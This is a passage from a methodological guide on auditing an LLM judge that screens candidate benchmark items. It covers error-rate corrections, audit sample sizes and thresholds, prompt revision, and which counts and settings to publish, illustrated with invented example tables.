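None of this reduces the sample needed to audit accepted items. If the judge passed all of them on every criterion, its verdicts are identical and can't help distinguish flawed items from sound ones. *R*² is then zero, and *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) shows that when predictions carry no information, the required sample is the same size as it would be without them. A confidence score could still help if it tends to be lower for the accepted items that are flawed.

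Another correction uses the judge's error rates directly. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng et al., 2025) recommends it partly because it remains unbiased when the base rate changes but the error rates don't. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu et al., 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference is more precise when the labelled items are a random sample of the pool.

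The condition about error rates matters because a judge's error rates can depend on which model's answers it is judging. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, scored judges by the share of correct answers they passed plus the share of wrong answers they failed, minus 1, so that 0 means no better than chance. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 when judging one model's answers and 0.09 when judging another's. Using the same error rates for both models can reverse which one appears better. This is another reason to recalibrate when candidates come from a new source.

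### When an audit should change the screen

The team should write down its limits before the audit, or it will be tempted to find that whatever the audit shows is acceptable.

Under the earlier cost rule, a criterion can stay hard only if at most 25 percent of the items it automatically rejects are sound. For 95 percent confidence that the share is below this limit, a sample of 50 can contain no more than 7 sound items. The arithmetic team finds 4 sound items among 50 rejected as off-topic, so that criterion stays hard. It finds 24 among 50 rejected for not being self-contained, so that criterion becomes soft and all 700 items it rejected go to reviewers. Safety and privacy criteria can have looser limits because a missed case could do harm.

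A prompt needs revision when several errors have the same cause. If most of the 24 sound questions mention a menu or a timetable and also give all the necessary figures, the judge is probably treating any mention of a document as a missing attachment. Adding one such question to the prompt as a passing example may fix the problem. The team then reruns its known items and draws a new audit sample. It can't reuse the old sample, because it wrote the new prompt to fit those errors.

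Suppose the team wants at most 5 percent of accepted items to be flawed. It can then tolerate up to 8 flawed items in a sample of 300, so the 6 found in English are acceptable. The interval for the Welsh flaw rate is 7.1 to 26.6 percent, entirely above the limit. The team therefore suspends automatic acceptance for Welsh and has reviewers read all 200 Welsh items, while automatic acceptance continues in English.

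When the interval includes the limit, the team should either use a larger sample or leave the decision to reviewers. It shouldn't keep adding a few items at a time until the result passes, because each check is another chance to pass by luck. If the team wants to check twice, it can plan both checks beforehand and allow a 2.5 percent chance of error at each.

Some flaws justify stopping no matter how rare they are. If an auditor finds one real patient's medical record among the accepted items, the team should suspend acceptance and search the rest before releasing anything.

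### What to publish

Readers need the counts as well as the method to know how often the screen was wrong. The arithmetic team's report could begin with a table of the flags and how reviewers judged them. In this example, each rejected item has exactly one hard flag, and 50 routed items have both soft flags.

| Criterion | Rule | Items flagged | Human check (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Hard | 150 | 18 of 50 sound: 36% (23–51%) |
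| No private data | Hard | 200 | 15 of 50 sound: 30% (18–45%) |
| Concerns arithmetic | Hard | 800 | 4 of 50 sound: 8% (2–19%) |
| Self-contained | Hard, then soft | 700 | 24 of 50 sound: 48% (34–63%); full review found 340 of 700 sound |
| Wording allows one answer | Soft | 900 | Reviewers confirmed 520 flags |
| No contradictory requirements | Soft | 500 | Reviewers confirmed 260 flags |

A second table covers the outcomes and the settings. The team should also publish the complete run records where it can.

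| What to report | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Candidates after removing duplicates | 10,000 |
| First outcome | 6,800 accepted, 1,850 rejected, 1,350 routed |
| Outcome after the audit | 6,600 accepted, 1,150 rejected, 2,250 sent to reviewers |
| Reviewers' decisions | 1,112 admitted as written, 700 revised, 438 rejected |
| Corrections from the audit | 37 rejected items restored, 6 accepted items repaired |
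| Final benchmark | 8,449 items |
| Flawed items among those accepted | English: 6 of 300, 2% (0.7–4.3%); Welsh: 9 of 60, 15% (7.1–26.6%), followed by full review |
| Audit method | Random within each group; two people per item; verdicts hidden; third person settled disagreements |
| Judge | Model J, version of 14 October 2026, run through its maker's own service |
| Settings | Temperature 0; one call per criterion; one run, with hard flags repeated four times at temperature 1 |
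| Prompts | All six published in full, with both versions of the self-contained criterion |
| Models in other roles | None wrote items or set their difficulty; a program grades the answers |
| Rejected items | 1,234 of 1,551 released with verdicts and reasons; 317 withheld for safety or privacy |

Releasing rejected items lets other people check whether the screen discarded a particular dialect, topic or kind of difficulty. The team needs the right to publish them, so it should ask contributors for permission at the start.
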